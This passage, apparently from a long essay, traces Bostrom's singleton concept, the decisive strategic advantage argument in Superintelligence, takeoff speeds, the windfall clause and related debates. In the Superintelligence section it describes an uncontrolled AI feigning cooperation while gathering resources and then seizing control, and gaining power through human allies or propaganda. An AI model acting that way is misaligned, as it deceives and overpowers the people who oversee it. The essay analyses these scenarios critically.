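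Max More, the founder of extropianism, had already replied to Joy in 2000. He argued that relinquishment could not work without authoritarian enforcement and would sacrifice the people new technology could save. He later set out a "proactionary" alternative to precaution, which he applied to nanotechnology in the same issue of the Journal of Geoethical Nanotechnology as Treder's talk.

These replies are more effective against Joy than against Phoenix and Treder, who had designed their plan around the risk of a black market. They are also a weak answer to Gubrud's arms race. Genetic engineers avoided serious accidents under their own rules, but in the same decade the Soviet Union began a huge secret biological weapons programme, breaching a treaty it had signed. Self-regulation by scientists could not have prevented that. The Foresight Institute's *Defend Against Physical Threats* later returned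 to Drexler's shields under the heading "Multipolar Active Shields", which suggests a defence without a single power in charge.

### What became of the technology

Phoenix saw "very little doubt" that molecular manufacturing would arrive within three decades and thought it might take only ten years, according to the Kurzweil Library's *Molecular Manufacturing* (2003). The ten years ended in 2013, and nobody has yet built a nanofactory. The three decades end in 2033. Richard Smalley, a Nobel laureate in chemistry, argued from 2001 that assemblers could not work because their "fingers" would be too fat and too sticky to place individual atoms. Drexler replied that he had never proposed such fingers, and neither persuaded the other.

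Most of the money, and the name "nanotechnology", went to materials science. *Nanoethics as a Discipline?*, in *The New Atlantis*, lists cosmetics, stain-resistant clothing and antibacterial food containers among nanotechnology products. Open Philanthropy found little explicit academic attention to Drexler's kind of manufacturing, though fields that might lead to it, such as DNA nanotechnology, were active.

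This does not refute Gubrud's argument, which was about what would happen if the machines existed, but it is a reason not to build powerful institutions on a confident forecast. If governments had followed the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology's advice in 2003, they might by now have an international inspectorate with authority over laboratories, even though there are no nanofactories.

Gubrud had also written that advanced artificial intelligence might produce essentially the same dilemmas even if assemblers proved unworkable, because it could automate both weapons production and war. Drexler later became a senior research fellow at the Future of Humanity Institute, where, according to the EA Forum's *Eric Drexler*, his research turned to the risks of AI.

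## The singleton concept of 2005

Drexler's leading force, Gubrud's "single global regime" and the central controller of every nanofactory were different proposals, but each would have put some authority above all its rivals. Bostrom's word "singleton" covers every such arrangement. He had used it since 1998, though that November he told the extropian list that he was still looking for "a really good definition". He published some informal remarks on the subject in 2002 and wrote them up in 2005 as *What is a Singleton?*, a seven-page note that a philosophy journal printed the following year.

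### Two powers, many forms

In set theory, a singleton is a set with only one member. Bostrom borrowed the word for a world order with a single agency at the top. In the note, he listed two powers that this agency would have. It could prevent any internal or external threat to its own existence and supremacy, and it could control the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory.

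This is stricter than his 1998 definition, which required only that a singleton face no external competition. A world government that might fall to a coup next year would have met the old definition but not the new one. A federation that taxed everyone but could not stop its largest member from leaving would lack the first power, and a world police force that could crush any revolt but could not raise a tax would lack the second.

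A government of the whole Earth would not be a singleton if independent space colonies or alien civilizations were within reach. But the universe could contain many singletons if they were too far apart to affect one another.

Bostrom's examples include a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship and a friendly superintelligent machine too powerful for anyone to thwart. A human mind copied into a computer and enhanced until it dominated the world would also count. In an earlier paper he had also included a stable alliance of leading powers. None of these has to be internally uniform. A machine might enforce a few background conditions, such as security, and otherwise be almost undetectable in daily life. Bostrom warned against assuming that a singleton would be rigid, unimaginative and keen to expand its own powers, as large human bureaucracies often are.

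His last two examples have no ruler. In one, all sufficiently advanced people or cultures come to accept fundamentally the same values, and together they form an "agency" in his broad sense. Bostrom had considered this idea in his 1997 essay on prediction, where he asked whether all advanced civilizations might tend towards the same state. He also told a story he called "somewhat ludicrous", in which every civilization like ours produces one of two zealous religions, with roughly equal probability. Whichever one appears uses drugs and implanted electrodes to keep its followers and win converts, takes over the Earth, and then fills space with giant centrifuges spinning inscriptions in praise of its god.

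The other example is a self-enforcing moral code, whose followers give preferential treatment to one another. Once enough people have joined, outsiders do better by joining too, and the code spreads to everyone. Suppose a follower loses one point by obeying the code and gains four points from preferential treatment if everybody else follows it, two if half of them do, and so on. If followers can always recognise a fake, joining is worthwhile once more than a quarter of the others have joined. If they detect only half of the fakes, honest membership is better than pretending only once more than half have joined. If they detect fewer than a quarter, pretending is always better and the code never becomes established. Bostrom accordingly made it a condition that people could monitor and enforce compliance well enough.

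### Does a moral code have both powers?

Shared values alone would probably not provide either power. If everyone agrees, nobody threatens the arrangement, but that does not mean they could stop a threat. Somebody might later change their mind and build an army of self-copying machines, and the others would then need detectors, weapons and a way to decide when to use them. The self-enforcing code comes a little closer because its followers punish outsiders. But they do so by withdrawing favours, which would hardly matter to someone who could make everything they needed at home.

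The power to tax and allocate territory is harder still. A code could contain a rule for dividing up land, but people would disagree about how it applied to unforeseen cases, and somebody would have to settle the matter. People with the same values can also want different outcomes. Two people might agree that ruling the world is the best thing in life, but each would want to be the ruler. Even people who share unselfish goals can fail to coordinate because they have different information.

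Bostrom partly anticipated this, saying that a code would constitute a singleton only if it were prescriptive enough to produce coordinated, goal-oriented behaviour across world society. A code that did all of this would probably need inspectors and judges, and so look much more like a government than his example suggests. Later usage has loosened the requirement. In the EA Forum's entry on the term, Pablo writes that humanity is a singleton if it behaves "roughly like a coherent agent". A shared morality fits this description more easily, but the description omits the ability to defeat challengers, which worries most critics of a singleton.

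### Four problems for a singleton to solve

Bostrom thought that every singleton would share one essential property, the ability to solve global coordination problems. He gave four examples that may be unsolvable while many independent agencies share the top level:

- **Arms races.** Powerful weapons, including those based on nanotechnology, could cause enormous destruction or extinction, and an arms race is expensive even if no war follows.
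- **A race to colonize space.** Competing colonists could burn up resources that everybody might otherwise have used better.
- **Extreme inequality.** One state, elite group or individual could gain a decisive technological lead and use it to harm everyone else or take most of the world's resources.
- **Bad evolutionary paths.** Competition could gradually favour kinds of life that nobody would have chosen.

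Bostrom took the problem of arms races from Gubrud's work on nanotechnology, and the prisoner's dilemma describes it reasonably well. Extreme inequality is different because whoever gained the lead (which Bostrom would later call a "decisive strategic advantage") might form a singleton themselves, so a singleton would not by itself solve the problem. He argued that one created beforehand could have shared the benefits more fairly. The other two problems depend on the idea that competition can select against what people value, which he took partly from Robin Hanson.

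### Burning the cosmic commons

In *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, Hanson (1998) tried to explain why astronomers see no sign of aliens. He imagined colonists who send "seeds" to other stars. Each seed that survives the journey grows into a colony that launches more seeds. Whoever reaches an empty star first keeps it, because nobody can enforce property rights there. He also assumed that colonists want different things, or at least that their wants can change, and that colonization has been going on for a long time.

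Suppose each colony at the front could send out seeds of which two, on average, survived. Some of their descendants could then give up numbers for speed, for instance by launching earlier from each star, and would pull ahead to become the new front. This continues until no strategy can go faster without dying out. At that point, exactly one seed per colony survives on average, however many it launches. Colonists who stay to build something lasting fall behind and find the stars ahead of them already taken.

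Hanson compared the result to a wildfire that burns the easy kindling and leaves charcoal, ash and some slow-burning trunks. Colonists with other priorities drop back, so those at the front need not enjoy their lives or have any purpose besides travelling.

Bostrom wrote that this model predicts what would happen without a singleton. His claim goes somewhat further than Hanson's assumptions, since colonists without a singleton might conceivably enforce property rights by treaty. Hanson listed property rights and coordination among colonies as subjects for further work. In a later popular version, he wrote that the outcome depends on how strongly our descendants coordinate during a crucial era (Hanson 2008).

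But enforcement would be difficult for anyone. In a March 1998 discussion with Wei Dai on the extropian list, Hanson said that the resources needed to catch colonists who get ahead of the wave rise roughly exponentially with their lead. A singleton that stayed on Earth would have the same difficulty catching them. Bostrom proposed designing every colonist with a fundamental desire to obey the singleton's basic laws and to pass that desire on to any offspring. He suggested that the singleton could delay large-scale colonization until it knew how to do this. The singleton would therefore have to exist, and control everyone with a spaceship, before the first wave left.

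The strength of the selection also depends on the distance between stops. In Hanson's model the colonists make short hops, so the fastest have many generations in which to outdo the rest. *Space races*, a paper from the Future of Humanity Institute, contrasts this with long-range colonization, in which a few launches cover enormous distances. This takes fewer generations, so competition has less opportunity to change what the colonists are like.

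### Selection against what people value

Bostrom (2004), in *The Future of Human Evolution*, worried that something similar could happen on Earth. He had circulated a draft in 2001, so the argument is older than the note that relies on it. He argued against the "Panglossian" view that evolution, having produced consciousness, language and prosperity, will keep improving things. Observers exist only on planets where evolution has gone well, so people would see an encouraging past even if evolution had failed on nearly every other planet. The trend could also stop, even if it has been dependable so far.

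He described two ways this might happen. In the first, people copy their minds into computers and begin to buy abilities from specialists, starting with modules for arithmetic and language and eventually including one that makes decisions about their personal lives. More efficient competitors displace those who insist on doing their own thinking. The resulting society may be rich and extremely clever but contain no conscious beings. In the second, the workers remain conscious, but the winners never stop working. Humour, love, art and friendship disappear because they no longer help anyone to compete.

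Bostrom's "eudaemonic agents", people who keep their consciousness and their hobbies, could be outcompeted without dying out. Suppose they begin as 99% of the population and grow by 9% a year, while tireless competitors grow by 10%. Both groups keep growing, but after about five hundred years they are equal in size, and after a thousand the eudaemonic agents make up only 1% of the population. Minds that can copy themselves might double their numbers in days, in which case the change would be very quick.

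In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi gives the spread of agriculture as a historical example of competition leading humanity to an outcome few people would have chosen. The first farmers were more malnourished and diseased than hunter-gatherers, but their land fed more people, so they tended to win fights over territory. Foragers had to move, die or take up farming, and nobody was in a position to choose a different outcome for humanity.

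Bostrom considered two remedies. The first was to stop the ruthless competitors from arising, but some people alive now would gladly become one of them, and a society that prevented every new variant would have to ban most experimentation and change. He preferred the second, which was to change the conditions of competition. A government could tax outsourcing and subsidise the kinds of minds people value, so that those minds could compete.

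He gave three reasons against leaving this to the market. The more productive side might steal from the other, or bend the laws in its favour. Eudaemonic agents might change their preferences or have children who did not share them. And even if everybody wanted such agents to exist in the distant future, each person would have a reason to let others pay for it.

A country that taxed its most efficient workers would fall behind a neighbour that did not. It would have to give up the policy or lose its influence, and in Bostrom's words selection would "simply reemerge at a higher level". The country might even foresee this and abandon the policy in advance. The case for a singleton is that it has no neighbours to compete with, so it could keep the tax even if this made it less productive.

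Bostrom's argument is conditional, since he said there was no strong reason for or against thinking that evolution was heading towards either outcome. He added that even if only a singleton could prevent disaster, which policies made sense now was a separate question, because creating a singleton might allow an oppressive regime to become global and permanent.

### Would anything else work?

Assadi, who wrote for the Center for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, names two alternatives to world government. One is strong coordination among many parties. In the 1970s the fishers of Alanya in Turkey limited the number of licences, divided the sea into numbered spots and drew lots for them. Each boat moved to the next spot every day, and the fishers enforced the rules themselves. The other alternative is a strong advantage for defenders. Islanders in the Indian Ocean could keep hunting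 and gathering long after farmers had taken over the mainland, because the farmers had no ships that could reach them.

Alanya is only modest evidence about rival powers, since its fishers all lived under one state and no crew could have conquered the rest. The definition of a singleton is also a problem, because Bostrom would apply it to an alliance of great powers whose agreement no member could break and no outsider could challenge. The claim that only a singleton can control evolution is therefore harder to refute than it looks, since any coordination strong enough to control evolution may count as a singleton.

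Defence is a better counterexample, because it needs no top-level agency under any definition. A community that can hold its territory with few resources can survive without maximizing its fitness. Bostrom would reply that the community keeps only what it already has, while the fitness-maximizers take the rest of the universe, which he considered a tremendous loss in its own right. But as Assadi suggests, a patient community might avoid even that loss by competing as hard as anyone while territory was available, then turning to what it valued once it was safe.

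Assadi does not estimate how probable any of this is, but he shows how to calculate a minimum probability. If someone thinks there is a 50% chance that there will be no world government, a 50% chance that coordination will then fail too, and a 50% chance that defence will not help either, the chance of a future that nobody chose is at least 12.5%, ignoring the possibility of earlier extinction.

### One basket

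The main disadvantage Bostrom listed is that if a singleton goes bad, a whole civilization goes bad. When a single state goes bad, the existence of other states limits the damage. A state with a ruinous economic system may lose ground to its competitors. Other states may invade or intervene, and some of its people may leave. Inventions can arrive from abroad, and people who see a better life across the border may be inspired to seek reform or revolution. None of this would help the subjects of a bad singleton. The economists Bryan Caplan and Robin Hanson later based much of their opposition to world government on similar concerns.

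The loss can be illustrated by comparing ten equal states, each with a one in ten chance of becoming a tyranny, with a singleton that has the same chance. On average, a tenth of humanity ends up under tyranny in both cases. But if the ten states' fates are independent, the chance that all of them become tyrannies is one in ten billion, so there will almost certainly be a free country somewhere to flee to or copy. With the singleton, there is a one in ten chance that no free country is left. For someone who cares mainly about permanent loss, this difference matters far more than the average.

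Bostrom suggested that a good singleton might keep a variety of societies within it to reduce the danger. There would then still be examples to learn from and perhaps places to move to, but the agency at the top would face no invasion or other outside pressure, because by definition it can defeat every challenge. He also thought that a singleton might be stable forever if surveillance and mind control became good enough. The argument from evolution needs something close to that stability, since selection would resume as soon as the singleton fell apart. However, the same stability would leave no hope of ending a bad singleton.

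He also listed less dramatic disadvantages. Some singletons would add layers of bureaucracy, whose burden might or might not outweigh the savings from better coordination. Trying to create a singleton by force could start a war with powers strong enough to resist, although he noted that trying to prevent one could also be dangerous.

### The singleton hypothesis

Bostrom also hypothesized that intelligent life that began on Earth will sooner or later form a singleton. He called this an open question but thought it "more likely true than not".

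Bostrom's historical evidence was the growing scale of social organisation, from hunter-gatherer bands to chiefdoms, city-states, nation states, regional alliances and international institutions. He took this trend from Robert Wright's book *Nonzero* and said that extrapolating it leads to a singleton. He also expected surveillance, reliable lie detection and artificial intelligence to make a singleton easier to create, while cryptography might make centralised control harder. A catastrophe could speed up the process, as the world wars had led to the League of Nations and the United Nations. A singleton could also form if a single agency got so far ahead in artificial intelligence or nanotechnology that it could stop everyone else from catching up.

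The trend is real, but it does not show that the last step will happen. Assadi counters that no state has ever ruled the whole world. The number of independent states has also risen greatly since 1945, as empires broke up. People have often accepted a larger government because they feared a common enemy, but the last two powers on Earth would have no such enemy to unite them, unless they came to fear their own weapons enough.

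The wording of the hypothesis also makes it easier to believe. Bostrom's "singleton thesis" of September 1998 was that a permanent singleton would form in the non-distant future. The 2005 version does not require the singleton to be permanent or to form by a particular date. If the chance of a singleton forming were a constant 1% per century, the probability would be about 63% after ten thousand years and over 99% after fifty thousand. Someone could therefore accept the 2005 hypothesis while thinking a singleton very unlikely within any living person's lifetime.

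The singleton hypothesis would be refuted if humanity went extinct before forming a singleton, or spread so far as independent colonies that no one could ever unite them. In 1998 Bostrom said that Hanson's colonization race was incompatible with the hypothesis because it would be globally wasteful. But he also said that the hypothesis did not specify the singleton's goals. A singleton whose only goal was to expand as fast as possible might send out the same waves of seeds, and an astronomer in another galaxy could not easily tell the two apart. The hypothesis therefore has definite content, but most of the events that would refute it are either very distant or would leave nobody to notice.

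### Good, bad or neutral

Bostrom wrote that singletons could be "good, bad, or neutral", which is plainly true under his definition, since it covers both a democratic republic and a dictatorship. That doesn't make the argument around the definition neutral. In the journal abstract, Bostrom went straight from those words to a reason for favouring a singleton "of a good type" and didn't mention the disadvantages, though the note itself discusses them in a separate section.

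The phrase "of a good type" matters because any singleton can solve coordination problems, but whether this benefits anyone depends on the agency's goals. A world dictatorship could end arms races and then use the same ability to prevent dissidents from ever meeting. To decide whether a singleton would be worth having, one needs to know how likely it is to be good. If a good singleton is worth 100, a bad one 0 and a world of many powers 40, creating a singleton is a reasonable gamble only if its chance of being good is above 40%. The threshold is higher if waiting would improve the odds, because a world of many powers can still form a singleton later, while a bad singleton may be permanent. Bostrom did not estimate this chance, and without an estimate his lists cannot show whether the advantages outweigh the disadvantages.

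Bostrom also did not recommend creating a singleton. But a reader who accepts his forecast that one will probably form has less reason to ask whether the world should have one, and more reason to ask who will create it and on what terms. Bostrom touched on those last two questions in his remark about inequality, which compares a singleton that many people agree on in advance with one that belongs to whoever wins the race.

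## Decisive strategic advantage and the common good principle in "Superintelligence"

In 2005 Bostrom offered the singleton as a concept for thinking about humanity's possible futures, and he thought a lead in artificial intelligence was one of several ways one might form. In *Superintelligence* (2014), it became the main way. Bostrom argued that whoever built the first superintelligence, a machine that greatly outperforms people at almost every intellectual task, might be able to take control of the world. If so, a single research project could create a singleton, perhaps within days.

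Whether this happens depends on how fast the machine improves, how far behind the other projects are, whether the resulting lead is large enough for its holder to defeat everyone else, and whether the holder chooses to use it.

### How fast a takeoff could be

Bostrom called the period of rapid improvement the "takeoff". It begins when a machine roughly matches an ordinary adult in general reasoning, and ends when it vastly exceeds humanity's combined abilities. A slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, which would give governments time to negotiate treaties. A moderate one lasts months or years. A fast one lasts minutes, hours or days, so almost everything would depend on preparations made beforehand. Bostrom thought a slow takeoff less likely than the other two but did not rule it out.

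He reasoned from a simple equation:

dI/dt = O / R

Here I is the machine's intelligence, O is "optimization power", the skilled effort that goes into improving it, and R is "recalcitrance", how hard it is to improve. Bostrom expected effort to grow during the takeoff, first because a promising project attracts money and researchers, and later because the machine does the research itself. "Crossover" was his term for the point where the machine contributes more than everyone else. Recalcitrance might also be low near the human level. A machine that could read as well as a ten-year-old, but much faster, might master a large library in weeks, and its owners could buy more computers to run it.

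If the machine does all the work and recalcitrance stays constant, its intelligence grows exponentially. If recalcitrance instead rises in proportion to intelligence, the two cancel out and intelligence grows linearly. Bostrom acknowledged that nobody knew how recalcitrance would behave near the human level. The equation therefore shows what an intelligence explosion would require, but it is not evidence that one will happen.

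### What a six-month lead is worth

If two projects follow the same path six months apart and neither learns from the other, the leader's advantage depends on how quickly capability doubles.

| Capability doubles every | The leader is ahead by a factor of |
|---|---|
| two years | 1.2 |
| three months | 4 |
| month | 64 |
| week | about 67 million |

The last figure is 2^26, one doubling for each week. A half-year lead that hardly matters in an ordinary industry could therefore be overwhelming during a fast takeoff.

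This factor stays constant throughout the race if growth is exponential, but increases if the growth rate rises. In one of Bostrom's illustrations, recalcitrance falls as the machine improves, and capability doubles every eighteen months until the crossover. The next doubling takes only seven and a half months, and the formula gives infinite intelligence after eighteen months, though growth would hit physical limits first. When the leader on this curve reaches the crossover, a rival six months behind has about four-fifths of its capability. By the time the leader has improved a thousandfold, the rival has less than half a per cent of the leader's capability.

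Bostrom also examined past leads in six strategic technologies, from the atomic bomb to missiles with several warheads, and found that the second country trailed the first by about one to 60 months. These gaps are longer than a fast takeoff and shorter than a slow one. He concluded that two projects were very unlikely to go through a fast takeoff at the same time, that several would probably go through a slow one together, and that either outcome was possible in a moderate takeoff.

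Rivals can narrow a leading project's advantage by copying or stealing its work. But Bostrom argued that a project too far behind might not understand what it stole, and that an AI, unlike a company, has no disgruntled employees to bribe. He admitted in an endnote that a thief could carry away the AI's software on a portable drive.

### When a lead is decisive

A decisive strategic advantage is a lead in technology and other resources large enough to let its holder achieve complete world domination. The definition depends on the result, so no particular factor in the table is enough. A country with four times its rival's research capacity might still be unable to stop the rival's nuclear missiles, while a country with a smaller lead in the right technology might be able to disable them.

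KatjaGrace (2014), in *Superintelligence 7*, invited readers of the book to discuss this point. One reader, Joshua Fox, gave the example of the Spanish conquests of the Aztecs and Incas, in each of which a few hundred men defeated an empire of millions. Others replied that European diseases had killed many of the defenders and that large numbers of local rebels had joined the invaders. Daniel Kokotajlo answered that an AI could also find human allies, perhaps by advising one side in a war. The example supports Bostrom's claim that a small group can win, but suggests that its success depends heavily on how divided its opponents are.

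The people who build a superintelligent machine may not be the ones who control it. The Manhattan Project employed about 130,000 people at its peak, but they answered to the American government. Bostrom expected governments to nationalise any project on their territory that seemed close to a takeoff, and powerful states to steal or destroy projects abroad. He was less sure that they would notice in time, since AI research needs much less equipment than building an atomic bomb.

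The machine might also pursue its own goals. Bostrom used the term "control problem" for the difficulty of making a superintelligence do what its makers intend. If they failed to solve it, the machine could pretend to cooperate while it gathered resources, and then use a decisive strategic advantage against everyone, including them.

### Why a machine might not hesitate

The United States was the only nuclear power from 1945 to 1949. Bostrom thought it might have had a decisive military advantage, or at least been in a position to get one. The philosopher Bertrand Russell seems to have favoured threatening the Soviet Union with war to make it accept international control of the bomb. The American government's gentler proposal, the Baruch plan of 1946, would have transferred its monopoly to a United Nations agency and barred the great powers from vetoing the punishment of violators. Stalin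 refused because the other members could easily have outvoted him.

Bostrom gave several reasons why a government might hold back from a takeover where an AI would not. A state will not normally bet all its territory on a one in ten chance of ten times as much. An AI that valued every extra unit of territory equally would be indifferent to that bet, and would take it if the odds improved slightly. Governments also follow moral rules and are unsure what a takeover would lead to, whereas a superintelligence might have no such rules and could predict the outcome better.

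Conspirators must also worry about one another. If sixty members of a group of a hundred seize power, thirty-five of the sixty might then exclude the other twenty-five, and so on. A single unified AI would not have this problem. Finally, conquest by nuclear war would have caused appalling destruction, but a leader that could disarm every other country by pressing a button, without hurting anyone, would be much more tempted.

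Except for the last, these reasons apply mainly to an AI that acts on its own behalf. Officials who control an obedient AI still have their own consciences and rivals. Bostrom conceded that coups within the group might again be a problem in that case, although the group might by then have better ways to make binding promises. His argument therefore gives more reason to fear an uncontrolled AI than to expect a government to use an obedient one to take over.

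Bostrom also imagined a leader who persuaded most people in other countries to disarm with extremely effective propaganda. If the aim was to replace arms races with a fair and representative world government, he doubted that there would be even "a cogent moral objection". One fairly obvious objection is that people whom a superintelligence has talked out of their defences may not have freely agreed to anything. Bostrom did not recommend attempting this, and wrote that whether such a singleton was desirable would depend on what it was like and on the alternatives.

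### The wise-singleton sustainability threshold

A singleton might not need a superintelligence to have an enormous future. Bostrom defined a "wise-singleton sustainability threshold". A set of capabilities passes this threshold if a patient agent that understood existential risk and faced no intelligent opposition could use it to colonise and rebuild much of the accessible universe. He thought humanity had passed the threshold long ago, possibly when people had only fire and stone axes.

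Bostrom reasoned that asteroids and other natural dangers are unlikely to destroy humanity in the next few centuries. A united and patient humanity could therefore postpone dangerous technologies while it improved its education and decision-making. Present-day humanity falls short "merely" because it is neither a singleton nor wise. Bostrom put the stakes at 10^58 or more future lives, if one counts minds that run on computers.

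An agent that has passed the threshold and has no rivals can develop whatever it lacks later, so how capable it is at that point hardly matters, but an agent with rivals may lose to one that does not wait. This is the book's most direct argument that humanity's main problem is a lack of coordination, not technology.

But the definition leaves out most of the difficulty by assuming a wise ruler and no opposition. A real government that postponed synthetic biology for two centuries would have to stop everyone who wanted to start sooner. Humanity may well have the tools to survive under a wise singleton, but that doesn't make an actual singleton any more likely to be wise.

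### The trouble with many powers

In a multipolar world, several powers would have superintelligent machines and none could dominate the rest. Bostrom agreed that this would avoid some of the dangers of a singleton, but he expected it to create serious problems of its own.

Wages could fall below what a person needs to live, because machines would do the same work for less. Bostrom compared human workers to horses, whose numbers in the United States fell from about 26 million in 1915 to 2 million in the early 1950s. Unlike horses, people own capital and can organise politically. If owners received nearly all the income of a vastly larger economy, even a single country could support everyone on Earth with the same share of its income that many countries now spend on foreign aid.

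This would require people to keep control of their property or governments while surrounded by far more capable machines. Population growth could also undo it, because computer minds could double their numbers in minutes until each had barely enough to keep running. Employers could copy whichever minds were happiest to work for nothing, so legal freedom would not help the minds much. Bostrom also repeated his earlier worry that competition might favour minds with no consciousness.

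Bostrom doubted that a multipolar world would last. A second breakthrough could give one power a decisive advantage, even with a lead of only a few days, because research would by then be extremely fast. The powers might instead agree to stop competing, but each would have to verify that the others were not secretly designing weapons inside their computers. An agency strong enough to enforce such a treaty against great powers would "in effect" be a singleton. He allowed that the conflict might also continue indefinitely.

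Like the conclusion of the 2005 note, this one depends partly on how broad the definition is. People might gladly accept a treaty organisation with narrow powers over weapons but oppose a government that runs everything.

### The case for collaboration

Bostrom recommended a much milder course than the takeovers he analysed. He wanted AI developers to work together because a project that fears losing a race has a reason to neglect safety, as a model he built with Armstrong and Shulman suggested. Collaborators would also have less reason to attack one another and could share ideas about the control problem.

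Bostrom also thought they would share the benefits more widely. Everybody on Earth would bear the risk of a superintelligence, including people who had never agreed to it, so fairness seemed to require that everybody receive part of the gains. Sharing is also in most people's self-interest. There is more than one galaxy for every person alive, and most people would prefer a guaranteed galaxy to a one in a billion chance of a billion galaxies. Bostrom noted that this argument is weaker for people who care about being richer than others, or who could use extra wealth to buy thousands of years of life.

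International collaboration would be difficult to arrange. In 1986 Ronald Reagan offered to share missile defence technology with the Soviet Union, but Mikhail Gorbachev did not believe him because the Americans would not even share their technology for milking cows. A joint AI project would need tighter security than any existing scientific collaboration, and Bostrom thought its researchers might have to live in isolation until they finished.

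Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, doubted that all of this would be necessary. In comments in *Superintelligence 28*, he wrote that a secretive international project makes less sense if building AI is a long, gradual process. He also thought that safety and capability might conflict less than the race model assumed, since customers may reward companies whose products are safe. This is plausible for faults that customers notice, but customer pressure gives less protection against a machine that behaves well only until it is powerful enough to misbehave.

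Bostrom also uses the word "collaboration" oddly. He wrote that if projects did not collaborate before a fast takeoff, the winner would probably form a singleton, which is by definition "a highly collaborative social order". But he had also written that a singleton could be a tyranny, and few people would call subjects who cannot resist a tyrant collaborators, even though they are coordinated. Bostrom did allow for another outcome, in which a group of countries built a superintelligence together and refused to let the project become a world government.

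### What the common good principle requires

Ideally, countries should agree early to share the benefits of superintelligence, while none of them knows who will win the race to build it. But Bostrom thought that a formal agreement was unlikely before more people took superintelligence seriously, and that a joint project might produce superintelligence too soon. He therefore proposed starting with a moral norm, the common good principle, which holds that people should develop superintelligence "only for the benefit of all of humanity", guided by widely shared ethical ideals.

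A company could follow the principle by adopting a "windfall clause". Its shareholders would keep profits up to a very high ceiling, such as a trillion dollars a year, and the rest would go to humanity as a whole. States could make a similar promise about any country whose output exceeded, say, 90% of the world's. Bostrom thought the promise would cost a company almost nothing when it was made, because hardly any company expects to earn so much.

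In *The Windfall Clause*, O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues (2020) turned this idea into a detailed proposal at the Future of Humanity Institute. They set the ceiling as a share of world economic output instead of a fixed sum, and argued that American corporate law would permit such a promise. Lucas Perry, interviewing O'Keefe in the Future of Life Institute's *Distributing the Benefits of AI via the Windfall Clause with Cullen O'Keefe*, described the work as an effort to serve the common good principle.

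Bostrom presented the common good principle as a voluntary commitment that governments might later write into laws and treaties, and he said that it would eventually need specific requirements that others could verify. As it stands, the principle does not require a developer to slow down, submit to inspection or share control. A project could even use a decisive strategic advantage to rule the world without violating the principle, provided it means to benefit everyone. Two rivals could both endorse the principle and still race harder because each believes the other would abuse the advantage.

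The windfall clause is more precise but has a problem with timing. Companies can easily promise to share profits while those profits are remote, and can often withdraw the promise once the profits seem likely. In 2019, for example, OpenAI capped its first investors' returns at a hundred times their investment, but it removed the caps when it restructured in 2025. If a company reached the ceiling by gaining a decisive strategic advantage, no court could make it pay, because by definition it could defeat the government that enforces the court's rulings. One reader in the discussion of *Superintelligence 28* predicted that everybody would support the principle beforehand, but that the winner would then be unlikely to share.

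The principle may still do some good before that point. A public promise lets employees and voters hold a company to it, and Bostrom hoped that an early norm would have time to become entrenched. A conference of AI researchers at Asilomar in California adopted a close paraphrase in 2017, adding that the benefit should go to all humanity "rather than one state or organization". The addition rules out the most obvious way to abuse the original, but it too has no means of enforcement.

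### Hanson's objection and the evidence since

This would matter much less if no project could get far enough ahead. Robin Hanson argued in 2008 that none would. He was debating Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist whom Bostrom cites repeatedly in the book, who expected AI to "go FOOM". According to *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, Yudkowsky meant that one AI would become far more intelligent than anything else within weeks or hours, and could then quickly produce technology that would take humans decades.

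Hanson expected AI to develop more like farming or industry. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes his view that many people would invent and improve many technologies over decades or longer, and that each invention would help others to make the next. Firms buy, copy and steal one another's improvements, so a single firm would have to improve faster than all the others combined to leave them behind. AI Impacts' *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* paraphrases a common version of this objection, which adds that coalitions would form against any leader.

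In the discussion KatjaGrace led, Diego Caleiro argued that a team would not need to match the whole economy if it could steal resources or dominate one well-chosen part of the world, such as the armies of the northern hemisphere. The AI researcher Paul Christiano replied that a team with a billion-dollar budget would have only a modest fraction of the world's output even if it became 10,000 times as productive. After a thousandfold increase, he said, it would still be smaller than the world's armed forces, which could confiscate what it had. He agreed with Bostrom that a very rapid change could produce a decisive strategic advantage, especially if it took most of the world by surprise.

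Yudkowsky's main reply to Hanson was that earlier inventions had not improved the minds of the inventors. Unlike a steam engine, an AI researcher might build a better version of itself. This is a good reason to doubt that AI must follow the history of industry, but the improvement could still happen in many firms at once. A decisive lead also does not strictly require a sudden jump. As the table of doubling times illustrates, a six-month lead can be worth a great deal whenever progress is fast, even if it is continuous and every firm takes part.

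In early 2025 it was unclear whether AI sped up even ordinary programming. In a trial by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, experienced programmers took 19% longer when they could use AI tools. The trial tested the tools of that time, so it is weak evidence about what later systems can do for AI research. If AI did double the pace of progress, the leader's advantage would be squared. A rival six months behind would be a quarter as capable as the leader, instead of half as capable.

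Such an acceleration would support Yudkowsky's reply, but if rival firms accelerate together, Hanson could still be right that no project will outrun the rest. In 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were all near the front, which is closer to Hanson's forecast than to one project far ahead of the others.

Outsiders struggle to judge how far apart these companies are, because each keeps its strongest models private for a time. Hanson's forecast depends on improvements spreading between firms, but a leading firm gains more from keeping its improvements secret as AI research gets faster.

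## The vulnerable world hypothesis

*Superintelligence* was mostly about the danger of one project getting far ahead of everyone else. Five years later, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom (2019) examined almost the opposite danger, a destructive technology so cheap and simple that nobody could stop others from obtaining it. He asked what kind of world order could survive such a discovery. Sandberg had raised a similar worry with the extropians in 1998.

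### The urn and the easy bomb

Bostrom compared invention to pulling balls out of an urn. White balls are beneficial inventions, while grey ones do moderate harm or have mixed effects. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Humanity has not drawn one so far, which Bostrom attributed to luck rather than careful policy. People cannot put a ball back, because they cannot un-invent a technology.

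Bostrom's main example begins in 1933, when the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. A real atomic bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to make. Bostrom imagined that Szilard had instead discovered how to set off a nuclear explosion with a battery, a metal object and some glass.

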